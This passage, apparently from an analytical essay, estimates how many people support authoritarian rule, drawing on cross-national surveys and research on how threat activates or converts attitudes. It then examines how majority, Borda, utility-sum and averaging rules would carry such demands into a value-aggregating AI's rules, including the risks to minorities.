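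The underlying trait could still be stable. Weber cited a high correlation between one survey and the next, which means that people keep roughly the same rank, from most to least authoritarian. Everyone's score could fall together without changing that ranking, which may be what happened to the child-rearing scores after 2016. The trait might also determine who is most willing to follow a leader, while events determine the direction the leader takes them. Even if the trait is stable, a designer would not get a stable measure of support for a rule-bending leader. An AI that consulted Republicans in 2023 would have found about 24 percent in favor of one, and an AI that consulted them two years later would have found a majority. Averaging over several presidencies would remove some of that swing, although Democrats' smaller shifts would not fully offset it.

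### Twenty-four countries in 2023

The broadest baseline comes from Pew Research Center surveys of 3,576 adults in the United States in March 2023 and 27,285 adults in 23 other countries between February and May of that year. Respondents were asked whether several systems of government would be good or bad ways to run their country, including military rule and rule by a strong leader who can make decisions "without interference from parliament or the courts". In the median country, 31 percent approved of either or both of these two systems. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* gives a range from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India.

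India's 85 percent looks less alarming beside the country's other answers. In Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024), 82 percent of Indians approved of rule by experts, 80 percent of citizens voting directly on laws, 72 percent of military rule and 67 percent of an unchecked leader. A majority also approved of elected representatives making the laws, as majorities did in all 24 countries. Respondents could approve of more than one system, and many Indians approved of nearly all of them. At least some of the 85 percent must therefore want to keep their elections.

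Pew also asked an open question about what would make democracy work better, and hardly anyone proposed abolishing it. Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where at least 1 percent suggested a non-democratic system. People may hesitate to suggest this to an interviewer, and some give no answer at all, but the share is still far below the 31 percent who approved of an unchecked leader. Most of that 31 percent seem to have found the idea acceptable when someone else raised it but to have given it little thought otherwise.

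Support also changes over time in other countries. Between 2017 and 2023, approval of an unchecked leader rose from 27 to 50 percent in Mexico and from 6 to 16 percent in Germany, but fell from 29 to 20 percent in Italy. Pew Research Center recorded significant increases in eight of the 22 countries with earlier data and decreases in four.

### Counting countries or counting people

A median gives Sweden, with about ten million people, the same influence as India, with more than 1.4 billion. That is reasonable for describing a typical country, but a value-aggregating AI that served humanity would presumably count people. To see how much this matters, take the share in each country who called an unchecked leader good, multiply it by the country's population, add up the results and divide by the total population:

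average share = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₂₄s₂₄) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₄)

p is a country's population and s is the share who approve. The shares come from Pew Research Center, and the populations are rounded assumptions for 2023. For rows that group several countries, s is the weighted average of their shares.

| Countries | Assumed population (millions) | Share approving | People this represents (millions) |
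|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,430 | 67% | 958 |
| Indonesia | 278 | 51% | 142 |
| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | 339 | 45% | 153 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 385 | 40% | 152 |
| Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea | 212 | 31% | 66 |
| United States, Canada | 375 | 25% | 95 |
| Ten European countries | 413 | 19% | 78 |
| All 24 | 3,432 | 48% | 1,644 |

The median for this question is 26 percent, while the average weighted by population is 48 percent. The weighted average is higher because approval tends to be higher in poorer countries, and several of the poorer countries in the survey have very large populations.

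India accounts for well over half of the people who approve, and leaving it out lowers the average to 34 percent. If a habit of approving of everything had inflated India's figure by ten points, the average for all 24 countries would be four points too high. The translation and tone of the question in India can therefore shift an estimate for half the world. Counting only adults would also lower the result slightly, because children tend to make up a larger share of the population in the countries with the highest approval.

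These 24 countries contain less than half of humanity. Pakistan and Russia are missing, as is China, where people might not feel free to answer a pollster honestly about unchecked leaders. Including them could move the average either way. A company that consulted only Americans would get 26 percent, the same as the median country, and might wrongly conclude from the match that its sample represented the world.

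### Surveys that force a choice

Newer surveys avoid part of this problem by making people choose between systems. In August and September 2025, the pollster YouGov showed more than 14,000 people in 11 countries two statements about the best way to improve people's lives, one favoring elected representatives and the other a strong leader whom neither the legislature nor the courts can stop. In each country, between 55 and 80 percent chose democracy, according to the Center for American Progress Action Fund's *New GPA Report*. At most 45 percent can therefore have chosen the strong leader in Mexico, one of the 11 countries, whereas half of Mexicans approved of one when Pew asked about each system separately. The fund is a progressive advocacy group that wanted to show voters reject the far right, but the two statements seem evenly worded. The sample includes no country in Africa or Asia.

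Before asking U.S. adults about authoritarian government, the pollster Ipsos defined it as a system whose leaders have little accountability, no set limit on their time in office and control of government institutions. EconoTimes' *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (2026) reports that 81 percent preferred democracy and 18 percent favored authoritarian government. That 18 percent is half the share who had approved of a rule-bending leader a year earlier.

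A forced choice doesn't always produce a low figure. In July 2026 the Romanian pollster INSCOP found that 46.3 percent would accept an authoritarian regime if it provided more order and stability, while 47.2 percent preferred democracy even with more conflict and debate (Dumitrescu 2026, *Nearly half of Romanians would accept authoritarian regime that ensured order, stability*). The question assumes that the regime would provide order and stability, which real autocracies often fail to do, so the result is a poor guide to how many Romanians would back an actual strongman. It may better indicate what they would ask of a very capable AI, which might be able to provide both.

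People can also prefer something else to elections without wanting anyone to conform. The latest AmericasBarometer asked respondents in 20 countries whether they would rather have a system that guaranteed fair elections or one that guaranteed income and basic services. Noam Lupu, the political scientist who directs the project, reports that only 46 percent of Americans and 35 percent of Canadians chose elections, the two lowest figures, while 84 percent of Haitians did. Canada is unlikely to be the most authoritarian country in the Americas, so a low figure is weak evidence of demand for authoritarian order. Across Latin America, support for democracy and support for strongmen are both growing, according to Americas Quarterly's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026), which suggests that many people there don't see the two as opposites.

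### A defensible range

A defensible estimate for the United States is 15 to 40 percent. The lower end represents people who back a specific act of suppression or choose authoritarian government by name, and results for these measures cluster between 16 and 20 percent. The upper end represents people who agree with general calls for obedience and toughness. It is slightly below PRRI's 2024 figure because the 2025 figure is lower and the one-sided wording inflates both. The range is wide mainly because its two ends measure different things, rather than because of sampling error.

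For the 24 countries together, the corresponding range is roughly 25 to 50 percent, depending on whether each country or each person gets equal weight. This is a weaker estimate of the demand for enforced conformity, because Pew asked about leaders and armies rather than how people should speak, worship or live.

Agreeing with a statement is easy and commits nobody to a policy. Three times as many of PRRI's 2024 respondents wanted a leader who would crush evil as wanted a president who could limit opposing parties, and each person could decide what counted as evil. To want enforcement, a person also has to accept that officials will act against particular people, and perhaps that the other party will later hold the same power. An AI that treated agreement with slogans as instructions would enforce rules that most of the people who agreed had never requested.

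Support for coercion rises above the lower figure when the question gives a danger as the reason for it, even if the proposal is as concrete as censorship. In the Pell Center survey, 40 percent of voters supported taking citizenship away from Americans "determined to be a threat to the country" and deporting them, two and a half times the share who supported censoring hostile media. PRRI found in 2026 that 35 percent would have the president send federal agents to seize ballots wherever there were serious concerns about fraud.

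## How threat changes the estimate

Mentioning a danger in a survey question raises support for coercion, and real dangers might raise it across a whole population. Political psychologists broadly agree that threat matters, but they disagree about whom it changes. Some find that threat makes people who already have an authoritarian predisposition more intolerant (activation), while others find that it moves people without the predisposition towards authoritarian policies (conversion).

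### The authoritarian dynamic as an equation

Karen Stenner gives the best-known account of how threat activates authoritarianism in *Kindred Spirits, Common Spark*, a chapter of her 2005 book *The Authoritarian Dynamic*. She argues that a lasting predisposition turns into open intolerance when it meets normative threat. Large, mixed societies can't rely on common ancestry to hold them together, so they depend on respected authorities and shared values. People who long for sameness are therefore alarmed when leaders lose respect and citizens stop agreeing.

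Stenner and Jonathan Haidt (2018), in *Authoritarianism in America*, compress the theory into one line: intolerance of difference equals authoritarian predisposition times normative threat. Taken literally, that would mean no intolerance at all in a calm society. A regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, allows for some:

D = b₀ + b₁A + b₂N + b₃(A × N) + e

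D is how strongly a person demands authoritarian order, A is her predisposition, N is the normative threat she perceives, and e covers everything else about her. If A and N both run from 0 to 1, the coefficients have these meanings:

- b₀ is the demand expected from someone at the bottom of the predisposition scale who perceives no threat.
- b₁ is how much more someone at the top of the scale demands when neither person perceives a threat.
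- b₂ is the change that full threat makes in someone at the bottom.
- b₃ is the difference between the change at the top and the change at the bottom.

Threat therefore changes a person's demand by b₂ + b₃A. Stenner expects b₃ to be positive and b₂ to be zero or negative, so threat would widen the gap between the two ends of the scale. Researchers who favor the conversion account mostly study physical danger, which they use in place of N. They expect b₂ to be positive and b₃ to be negative, so the gap would narrow.

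Altemeyer thought that people learn to be more authoritarian in violent times, which would raise A itself and make b₃ unnecessary. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) discusses this view alongside the other two. British data give Altemeyer's view little support, at least for the child-rearing scale. Average scores were 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45 in three surveys between April 2016 and May 2017, a period that included the Brexit referendum and a deadly attack near Parliament.

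For a population, the average change is b₂ plus b₃ times the average score. If b₂ is negative enough, activation can leave a country far more divided without making it more authoritarian on average.

Ruth, the retired nurse, has an A of 1 on the four-pair scale, yet her political answers are mostly anti-authoritarian. If Stenner is right, those answers may describe Ruth only while she trusts her leaders. A few years of scandal and bitter public argument could change them, even if her views on raising children stayed the same. In *Authoritarianism* (2020), an essay for the British anti-extremism group HOPE not hate, Stenner puts about a third of people in liberal democracies in the predisposed group and says they might hardly differ from anyone else in reassuring conditions.

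The threat has to concern the group. Stenner finds that belief in national economic decline strengthens the link between authoritarian predisposition and intolerance, while household money trouble weakens it. She suggests that illness, grief or being a victim of crime distracts authoritarian people from worrying about the state of society. She also thinks their reaction to threat is more like anger than fear.

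### From surveys to experiments

Feldman and Stenner's *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism* (1997) provided the early evidence for activation. Much of the previous research had compared whole societies or periods, which can't show who within a society is changing. Feldman and Stenner instead used individuals' answers and several measures of the threat each person perceived. They found no direct effect of threat but a significant interaction between threat and predisposition, which means that b₂ in the equation is near zero and b₃ is positive.

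However, this research measured how threatened people already felt and didn't expose anyone to a threat. Growing intolerance could therefore be leading people to see their society as falling apart, rather than the other way around.

In her 2005 book, Stenner addressed this problem with experiments that randomly assigned people to threatening or reassuring conditions and then measured their racial, political and moral intolerance. Stenner and Haidt report that normative threat "dramatically" increased the influence of the predisposition on all three. They also claim that alarm in one area spreads to the others. Fear about Muslim immigration, for example, might lead authoritarian people to demand limits on free speech and a reversal of gay rights. If so, a single scare could affect every rule that a value-aggregating AI writes, including rules on unrelated subjects.

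Stenner's figures on the 2016 American presidential election suggest how large the effect is outside the laboratory. They come from a survey of 451 white Americans that Dalia Research, a German polling firm, ran a month after the vote. She counted people as normatively threatened if, for example, they thought that a rich elite controlled the government or that the country had gone in the wrong direction. Among left-wing people with high child-rearing scores, 49 percent of those who felt reassured had voted for Donald Trump, compared with 66 percent of those who felt threatened. Among right-wing people with low scores, the Trump vote was lower among the threatened (41 percent) than among the reassured (64 percent).

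The figures for people in the middle of the scale don't fit the theory well. Support for Trump rose from 28 to 53 percent among those on the left and from 56 to 76 percent among those on the right, more than it rose among authoritarian people on either side. If b₃ is positive, the biggest rise should be at the top of the scale. With 451 people spread over twelve combinations, this could be chance. It could also be ordinary politics, because Barack Obama was still president and people who disliked the country's direction had an obvious reason to vote for the other party. But among right-wing people with low scores, those who disliked the country's direction supported Trump less. Dissatisfaction with Obama can't explain that reversal, which is the best evidence for Stenner in these figures.

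### Who changed after September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 should have been a good test of activation. Americans went on to support policies that many people thought violated the country's ideals. *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror* (Hetherington and Suhay, 2011) used two national surveys to test the obvious explanation, that terrorism had made authoritarian people more aggressive. Less authoritarian people became more hawkish when they felt threatened by terrorism, but people with high authoritarianism scores did not.

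Hetherington's explanation is that authoritarian people watch for danger even in ordinary times, so an attack mostly confirms what they already believe. Other people are less worried to begin with, so their views have more room to change.

Later British data make it unlikely that authoritarians' answers barely change under threat because they are already the toughest possible (a ceiling effect). Authoritarian respondents scored between about 30 and 70 out of 100 on most questions, which left plenty of room for tougher answers, yet worry about terrorism made almost no difference to their scores on most questions.

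Hetherington and Suhay's result is compatible with Stenner's theory, because a terrorist attack is mainly a physical threat. The September 11 attacks may even have reduced normative threat. Republicans and Democrats sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the Capitol, trust in government reached its highest level in decades, and George W. Bush's approval rating broke records. Those weeks may have reassured people who fear disunity and failed leadership.

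### The British attacks of 2017

Stevens and Banducci found a case in which both kinds of threat rose together. On May 22, 2017, during a general election campaign, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. Twelve days later, attackers also killed people at London Bridge. British politicians did not unite as American ones had. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, linked the attacks to British foreign policy and cuts in police funding, and newspapers condemned him for past contacts with groups such as the Irish Republican Army.

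The British Election Study was interviewing about a thousand people a day when the Manchester bombing happened, so Stevens and Banducci could compare people interviewed before and after it, using child-rearing scores collected several months earlier. They counted people as worried about terrorism if they named it, or a related security issue, as the most important issue facing the country. The share who did so rose from 12 to 33 percent. People living near Manchester or London were more likely than others to name terrorism after the attacks but not before, so the attacks probably caused the rise.

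Stenner's measure of normative threat is the distance between where people place themselves on a left–right scale and where they place the main parties and their leaders. Someone who feels far from all of them presumably has little faith in anyone likely to govern. The bombing increased this distance only for people towards the top of the authoritarianism scale, by about a third of a standard deviation.

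Stevens and Banducci then put both threats into one regression, each with its own interaction term, and controlled for sex, age, education and party. Both patterns appeared. The table shows how much a person's views change, in points out of 100, as each threat goes from low (one standard deviation below the mean) to high (one above). Positive numbers are shifts toward conservative views. The columns for an average scorer are interpolated between the two ends of the authoritarianism scale, using the mean score of 0.44.

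| View | Terrorism: bottom of scale | Terrorism: top of scale | Terrorism: average scorer | Normative: bottom of scale | Normative: top of scale | Normative: average scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put immigration control before trade access | +18 | +10 | +14 | −3 | +7 | +1 |
| Feel British rather than European | +10 | +1 | +6 | −5 | +13 | +3 |
| Place oneself on the right | +5 | +1 | +3 | −11 | +9 | −2 |
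| Keep nuclear submarines | +9 | −1 | +5 | −12 | +5 | −5 |

Worry about terrorism was associated with more conservative views mainly among people who scored low on authoritarianism, as Hetherington and Suhay would expect. Normative threat pushed low and high scorers further apart, as Stenner would expect. These opposing shifts nearly cancel for an average scorer, who ends up slightly less conservative on two of the four questions.

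Part of the result for normative threat may come from how the index works. A person on the far left is by definition far from both main parties, so the index will classify many committed left-wingers as threatened, which creates a link between threat and left-wing views. This worry is less serious because Stevens and Banducci got the same pattern when they used dissatisfaction with British democracy instead of the index. Opinion on nuclear submarines is also a strange proxy for wanting to control one's fellow citizens. Stevens and Banducci report similar results for questions about punishment and about equal opportunities for minorities, although they could not test those questions in the same way.

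The table compares people who perceive more threat with people who perceive less. The bombing itself had a much smaller effect, because most people's perceptions didn't move from low to high. Stevens and Banducci estimate that, by changing how threatened people felt, the bombing raised the priority of immigration control by 3.7 points at the bottom of the scale and 5.9 at the top, and identification as British by 2.1 and 0.7 points. Even these estimates may be too high, because people interviewed after the bombing were slightly less likely to prefer Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, than their perceptions of threat would predict. There was weaker evidence of the same for immigration control.

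A survey of emotions after the November 2015 attacks in Paris found a similar division. According to Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that promotes open debate, more fearful people on the left and center-right leaned slightly more towards the far-right Front National, but the shifts were not statistically significant. Among people already on the far right, those who felt more anger were more likely to vote for the party. This finding fits Stenner's suggestion that activation is closer to anger, though the survey grouped people by ideology rather than by predisposition.

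### Whether threat causes the change

A difference between people who feel threatened and people who don't could exist without threat having changed anyone. Experiments can test whether threat changes people because they randomly assign who encounters it. *Does Threat Exposure Increase Conservatism?* reports four such experiments, with 3,872 participants, covering several kinds of threat and 26 measures of conservatism from earlier research. The measures included the RWA scale, social dominance orientation, general ideology and opinions on particular policies.

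Only Islamist terrorism had reliable effects. It increased support for conservative policies on terrorism but did not shift people's views to the right more broadly. The researchers also checked whether people with particular personality profiles reacted differently, but found little evidence of a general shift.

These experiments cast doubt on whether terrorism caused the wider changes in attitudes in the British data. People who named terrorism as the country's main problem were also less keen on public housing, and it is hard to see why a bombing would cause that. More likely, people who worry about terrorism already differ from those who don't in ways the controls missed. But an experimental exposure is much milder than a real bombing followed by weeks of news coverage, so the experiments may understate how widely a real attack affects people's attitudes.

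They are less of a problem for Stenner's theory, which predicts little change on average. But most of the evidence for her claim that alarm spreads from one issue to all the others now comes from her own work. Independent support would require experiments that create normative threat and report results separately for people at the top of the scale.

Howard Lavine and colleagues concluded in 2005 that threat leads authoritarian people to seek out information that agrees with what they already think. This was one of the better-known signs that threat changes how authoritarian people think, but it now looks shaky. FORRT's *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the study, by Klebba and Winter in 2024, and records it as a failure. The attempt was not an exact repeat, because Klebba and Winter changed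 the design to cover online disinformation. The original finding also concerned what people read rather than whom they want to silence.

The largest study points the other way but can't establish a cause. *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026) analyzes answers from 84,677 people and finds that those who felt more exposed to tangible dangers were more supportive of autocratic government. The association was stronger on the right than on the left, and stronger in rich Western democracies than elsewhere, but it held in all four groups. With that many respondents, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant, so the large sample doesn't show that the effect is large. And the study measured support for autocracy, not for enforced conformity.

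All the data came from a single round of surveys. As PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* points out, people who already favor authoritarian government may be more likely to see the world as threatening. Other research suggests that this is true of some of them. Dolan (2025), in *Right-wing authoritarianism linked to perceived threat from minoritized groups*, describes a cross-national study in which people high in right-wing authoritarianism tended to see minorities as a threat. Before the Manchester bombing, authoritarian people in Britain were already more likely than others to name terrorism as the main issue. The influence probably runs both ways, so the raw correlation exaggerates how much a new danger would increase support for authoritarian government.

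Party loyalty also complicates the estimate. *Immigration Threat, Partisanship, and Democratic Citizenship* describes an experiment in which people in the United States, Britain and Germany saw immigration presented as a threat and then said what makes a good citizen. In polarized settings, their reactions depended on their party. Whatever people's views on raising children, a politician's warning of an invasion may therefore alarm his supporters but only annoy everyone else.

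### What the pandemic adds

COVID-19 let researchers watch a threat rise and fall over a longer period. *The Motivational Role of Threat on Authoritarian Attitudes*, a thesis based mainly on surveys in New Zealand, separates authoritarianism into Altemeyer's three parts: submission, aggression and conventionalism. It followed the same people as the danger eased and found that their authoritarianism fell. Early in the pandemic, left-wing respondents were high on submission relative to the other two parts, and their submission declined as the danger passed.

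The thesis also reports an experiment in which Americans answered the authoritarianism questions before and after reading about domestic terrorism, COVID-19 or a neutral subject. Submission rose among those who read about either threat. The author suspects that left-wing people were deferring to scientists, whom they trusted, rather than to politicians. On this account, submission changes first, and aggression towards rule-breakers may follow if the authorities fail to deal with the danger.

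That ordering is tentative, but the difference between submission and aggression matters for the estimate. A person who stays indoors because epidemiologists advise it accepts their authority without wanting to punish anyone. Even someone who wants the government to enforce a lockdown may simply recognize that infections spread. Counting every such answer as demand for authoritarian order would treat sensible caution as a defect.

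*Authoritarianism, perceptions of security threats, and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stevens, Banducci and Horvath, 2023) cites earlier findings that people with the authoritarian predisposition tended to reject stronger government measures against the pandemic, while less authoritarian people were more supportive of them. The paper compares surveys from England in 2012 and 2020 that asked about the same ten dangers. Between the two years, authoritarian people's sense of threat rose more than other people's only for issues connected with outsiders, such as immigration. For infectious disease, there was more evidence of a fall than of a rise, despite the pandemic.

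Both findings are easier to explain if the virus is treated as a physical threat. It frightened people without the predisposition into accepting controls, but it didn't threaten the shared norms that authoritarian people care about. Lockdowns may even have threatened those norms by closing churches and breaking up family gatherings.

### More people, or stronger feelings

Activation mostly strengthens an existing demand, while conversion adds people who share it. In the imagined country, where a third of people want dissent suppressed, activation would make that third want it more. If the British figures are a guide, many of their opponents would also become more determined. Conversion would add people from the other two-thirds, but most of these converts would want suppression less intensely and for a particular purpose. These changes would affect a vote differently from a total weighted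 by how strongly each person feels.

The distinction between headcount and intensity is less clear for people whose demand is latent. Ruth is not among the third in a calm year, but if a political crisis activated her predisposition, she would add one more supporter as well as some intensity. Activation could therefore raise the headcount by up to the number of people like her. That number is uncertain because, although about 17 percent of Americans had high child-rearing scores in 2024 without scoring high on the RWA scale, some of them may hold strict views on children that are unrelated to politics.

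The two patterns also affect different rules. Conversion seems to increase demand only for measures against the danger in question, such as surveillance of suspected terrorists or limits on gatherings in a pandemic, so it gives an AI little reason to change what schools teach or whom people may marry. If Stenner is right about activation, an AI could also have reason to change those rules, because the demand would cover race, morals and politics together.

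People converted by threat also care whom coercive measures target. The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, summarizes experiments on counterterrorism policy in which support for such measures tended to fall significantly when the question led people to think of American citizens as the targets. Support rose when the targets were foreigners. An AI that recorded a policy's popularity but not whom people had pictured as its targets could apply the policy to citizens who had never agreed to be targeted.

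A physical attack in a united country should produce conversion alone. If politicians blame each other for the attack, conversion and activation can occur together, as they did in Britain. A corruption scandal or a disputed election might produce activation without physical danger, and a designer who watched only for bombings and epidemics would miss it.

### How large the allowance should be, and how long it lasts

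For an attack on the scale of Manchester, the evidence supports adding about five percentage points to demand for measures aimed at a specific danger. This figure is based on the largest estimated shift in opinion, 4 to 6 points on immigration control. Converting points on an opinion scale to shares of the population assumes that opinions are spread fairly evenly along the scale, so that a five-point shift moves about 5 percent of people past any given cutoff. For demands unrelated to the danger, adding one or two points is enough, and the experiments would justify adding none.

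A greater catastrophe could add more. If an entire population went from low to high concern about terrorism, its views on immigration control would shift by an average of about 14 points, based on the British figures. That is probably near the upper limit for an issue of this kind, because it treats the whole difference between worried and unworried people as an effect of the worry. Turning a 34 percent minority into a 51 percent majority would take a 17-point shift. One bombing is unlikely to produce that, though a smaller scare could create a majority in a population that was already close to evenly divided.

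Adding the five-point allowance to the American range of 15 to 40 percent gives about 20 to 45 percent for measures against a current danger. This estimate is crude because the allowance is based on a British figure, and the American surveys weren't taken in calm years. People who told pollsters in 2024 that the country needed a leader to crush evil may already have been reacting to normative threat. If so, the baseline includes some of the demand that the theory calls latent, and adding the allowance counts that demand twice.

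Good evidence suggests that threat can bring out demand that surveys otherwise miss, but the evidence is much weaker for Stenner's full claim that a third of the population has a latent authoritarianism that threat would activate. The interaction she describes between predisposition and threat appears in several data sets and in her own experiments. But less authoritarian people move in the opposite direction under threat, so activation may intensify demand at one end of the scale without adding much to the total. A separate allowance for activation should therefore be small for a population's average, though it might be large for how strongly people at the top of the scale feel.

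The part of the demand that comes from physical danger seems to fade with the danger, as it did in the New Zealand surveys. Stevens and Banducci expect the same for terrorism, because the less authoritarian people whose views shift have no underlying wish for control to sustain the change. But the demand can return quickly. The Russell Sage Foundation describes experiments, run years after September 11, in which reminders of the threat still raised support for coercion.

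Stevens and Banducci expect the effects of normative threat to last longer, especially if politicians keep telling people that the authorities have failed. Testing this prediction would require interviewing the same people several times after an attack. Stenner thinks authoritarian people can change quickly in either direction, and that a convincing show of unity would calm many of them. She would predict the fall in Republicans' RWA scores after Donald Trump returned to office, since their own leader was now in charge. Democrats' scores fell too, which she could attribute to less authoritarian people becoming more tolerant under normative threat. But an explanation that fits both parties so easily is suspect, and a change in how Democrats read the statements would explain the fall in their scores more simply.

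Laws often outlast the fear that produced them, and an AI's rules could too. If designers consulted people in the month after an attack and then made the result permanent, the AI would go on enforcing wishes those people no longer held.

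## What majority and averaging rules pass on

Activation and conversion change a population's demands in different ways, and the aggregation rule determines which changes reach an AI's rules. The training behind most chatbots works like a voting rule, though few developers chose one deliberately.

### Four ways to combine preferences

In a majority vote, each person picks one of two options, and the option with more supporters wins. With three or more options, people can vote on each pair separately. An option that wins all of its head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner. A rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

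Sometimes no option beats every other by majority vote. Suppose a third of the population ranks censorship first, surveillance second and curfews third. Another third ranks surveillance first, then curfews, then censorship, and the rest rank curfews first, then censorship, then surveillance. Two-thirds then prefer censorship to surveillance, two-thirds prefer surveillance to curfews, and two-thirds prefer curfews to censorship. Since every option loses to another, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result.

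In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this favors broadly acceptable options, so a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes can beat the first choice of a narrow majority.

A sum of utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights, adds up how much each person values each option and chooses the option with the highest total. When there are only two options, it chooses the side whose preferences are stronger in total. The other three rules all choose what the majority prefers in that case.

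### A hundred people and a common code

This example is invented, except for the share of high scorers, which matches PRRI's 2025 figure for Americans. Of 100 people, 35 score high in authoritarianism, 24 are mixed and 41 score low. An AI must choose whether to enforce a common code for how people dress, worship and speak in public or leave them free to differ. In calm times, all 35 high scorers and 8 of the mixed group back the code, and the other 57 people prefer freedom.

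The preferences of the 15 people whose way of life the code would punish have a strength of 3, and everyone else's have a strength of 1. The total for freedom is 42 + (15 × 3) = 87. Activation doubles the strength of the 35 high scorers' preferences. Conversion leads 13 more people to support the code, none of whom it would punish.

| Situation | Votes, code to freedom | Sum of strengths, code to freedom |
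|---|---|---|
| Calm | 43 to 57 | 43 to 87 |
| Activation | 43 to 57 | 78 to 87 |
| Activation, if the targets felt no more strongly than others | 43 to 57 | 78 to 57 |
| Conversion | 56 to 44 | 56 to 74 |
| Activation and conversion together | 56 to 44 | 91 to 74 |

Activation makes no difference to the vote, however angry the 35 become, but eight converts would reverse it. The five-point allowance for an attack like the Manchester bombing would leave the code just short, at 48 to 52, and 13 converts is close to the most the British data could justify. If support started closer to half, a much smaller scare would be enough for a majority. Weighted by population, 48 percent of people across the 24 countries Pew surveyed approved of an unchecked leader. That question wasn't about a common code, but the result shows that a worldwide vote on authoritarian questions could be close even in ordinary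 times.

Under the sum, neither kind of threat is enough to pass the code by itself. This result depends on how strongly the people the code would punish feel, and on there being 15 of them. If they felt no more strongly than anyone else, activation would pass the code with only 43 supporters. Activation would also pass a code that targeted 10 people instead of 15, by 78 to 77. A sum therefore protects the smallest minorities least, even if each member has just as much to lose.

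When activation and conversion happen together, as they did in Britain in 2017, the code wins under both rules. The British data also suggest that people low in authoritarianism become more determined under normative threat, which the illustration leaves out. If their preference for freedom strengthened enough, freedom could still have the higher total.

A sum doesn't always favor freedom. People can care as deeply about a shared way of life as others do about being left alone. If 23 of the code's 43 supporters had a strength of 3, the code would pass in calm times by 89 to 87, even though a clear majority opposed it. Someone who thinks a community should be able to set its own customs could also object that a sum lets 15 determined people block what 56 want.

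The sum also needs a measure of strength that people can't inflate. If the AI simply asked, each of the 43 could claim to care three times as much, raising their total to 129. A common remedy is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. But when there are only two options, every preference has a strength of 1, so the sum becomes a head count and the 15 lose their protection. To protect them, the AI needs some way to tell that a person punished for her religion loses more than a disapproving neighbor gains.

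### A majority that hardly cares

Thomas Cederborg gives an extreme case in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice, other things being equal, for a very powerful AI to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. That option wins every head-to-head vote, so any AI that meets the Condorcet criterion would choose it, no matter how little the majority cares or how much the minority would suffer.

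Ordinary politics seldom produces this result, even though elections count votes in the same way. Voters elect people to offices with constitutional limits and other formal and informal checks. Nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of a country without difficulty or risk, and a majority with only a weak wish to persecute the rest won't vote for it if it could lead to civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the difficulty and the risk, and that weak wish would then be enough to decide the outcome.

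No real majority agrees about everything. People in the majority on religion may be in the minority on language or sexuality, which gives them a reason to be careful about what majorities can do. But Cederborg needs complete agreement only because his AI chooses among whole futures, where a divided majority could lose to some other package. An AI that put each rule to a separate vote could enforce the code with the support of 56 people who agreed on nothing else. Cederborg adds that a majority unsure of winning would back down at once, which is part of the case for bargaining rules.

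In an extreme case, adding up utilities can let one person outweigh a great many others. Some proposals first rescale each person's utilities to have the same variance across all possible outcomes. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants one exact outcome and considers all others equally worthless. With a trillion possible outcomes, rescaling puts Bob's favorite about a million units above every other outcome. A person with ordinary preferences might have only a few units between her best and worst outcomes, so Bob would outweigh hundreds of thousands of people like her. With enough possible outcomes, he would outweigh billions.

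Few people are as single-minded as Bob, but a zealot who accepts only one social order is closer to him than a tolerant person who could live happily under many. This kind of rescaling would therefore tend to give zealots extra influence. Using the same 0-to-1 scale for everyone would stop Bob, but it would also remove the protection for the 15.

### Averaging values in the Moral Machine

Designers can also average people's values before any decision comes up. The best-known example uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning each participant's choices into a list of weights, such as how much the victims' ages matter to her. The car would follow the average of all the lists.

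Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined how averaging people's weights affects minorities in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). In their model, the population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. The groups disagree about some cases, and Feffer and colleagues calculated how many of those are decided the minority's way.

Even if everybody is honest, the minority wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' values move apart. For a minority of 43 percent, their geometry gives these results:

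| Cases on which the groups agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41% |
| 1 in 6 | 32% |
| 1 in 18 | 16% |

If the 43 supporters of the code were this minority, averaging would give them some of what they want even in calm years, whereas a separate majority vote on each case would give them nothing. But a scare would change outcomes less under averaging. If the groups agreed on half of all cases and a scare converted 13 people, the share of disputes that the code's supporters win would rise from 41 to about 58 percent under averaging, compared with a rise from zero to 100 percent under majority vote.

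Members of the majority can do better by misreporting, however. They can exaggerate their weights in the direction away from the minority until the average matches what they want. This works whatever the minority reports, and they don't need to coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that if each group settles on a fixed report that is its best reply to the other's, the majority wins every dispute. No such stable outcome exists when the groups are nearly equal in size and nearly opposed in values, as when a minority of 43 percent agrees with the majority on fewer than about 27 percent of cases.

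Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and following her preferences gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying, but few people would want a lottery to decide whether the state enforces a religion.

Real groups contain more disagreement than this model allows. Feffer and colleagues' exact results rely on that simplification, but they say the problems they identify don't simply disappear when members of a group differ.

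### How feedback training becomes a vote

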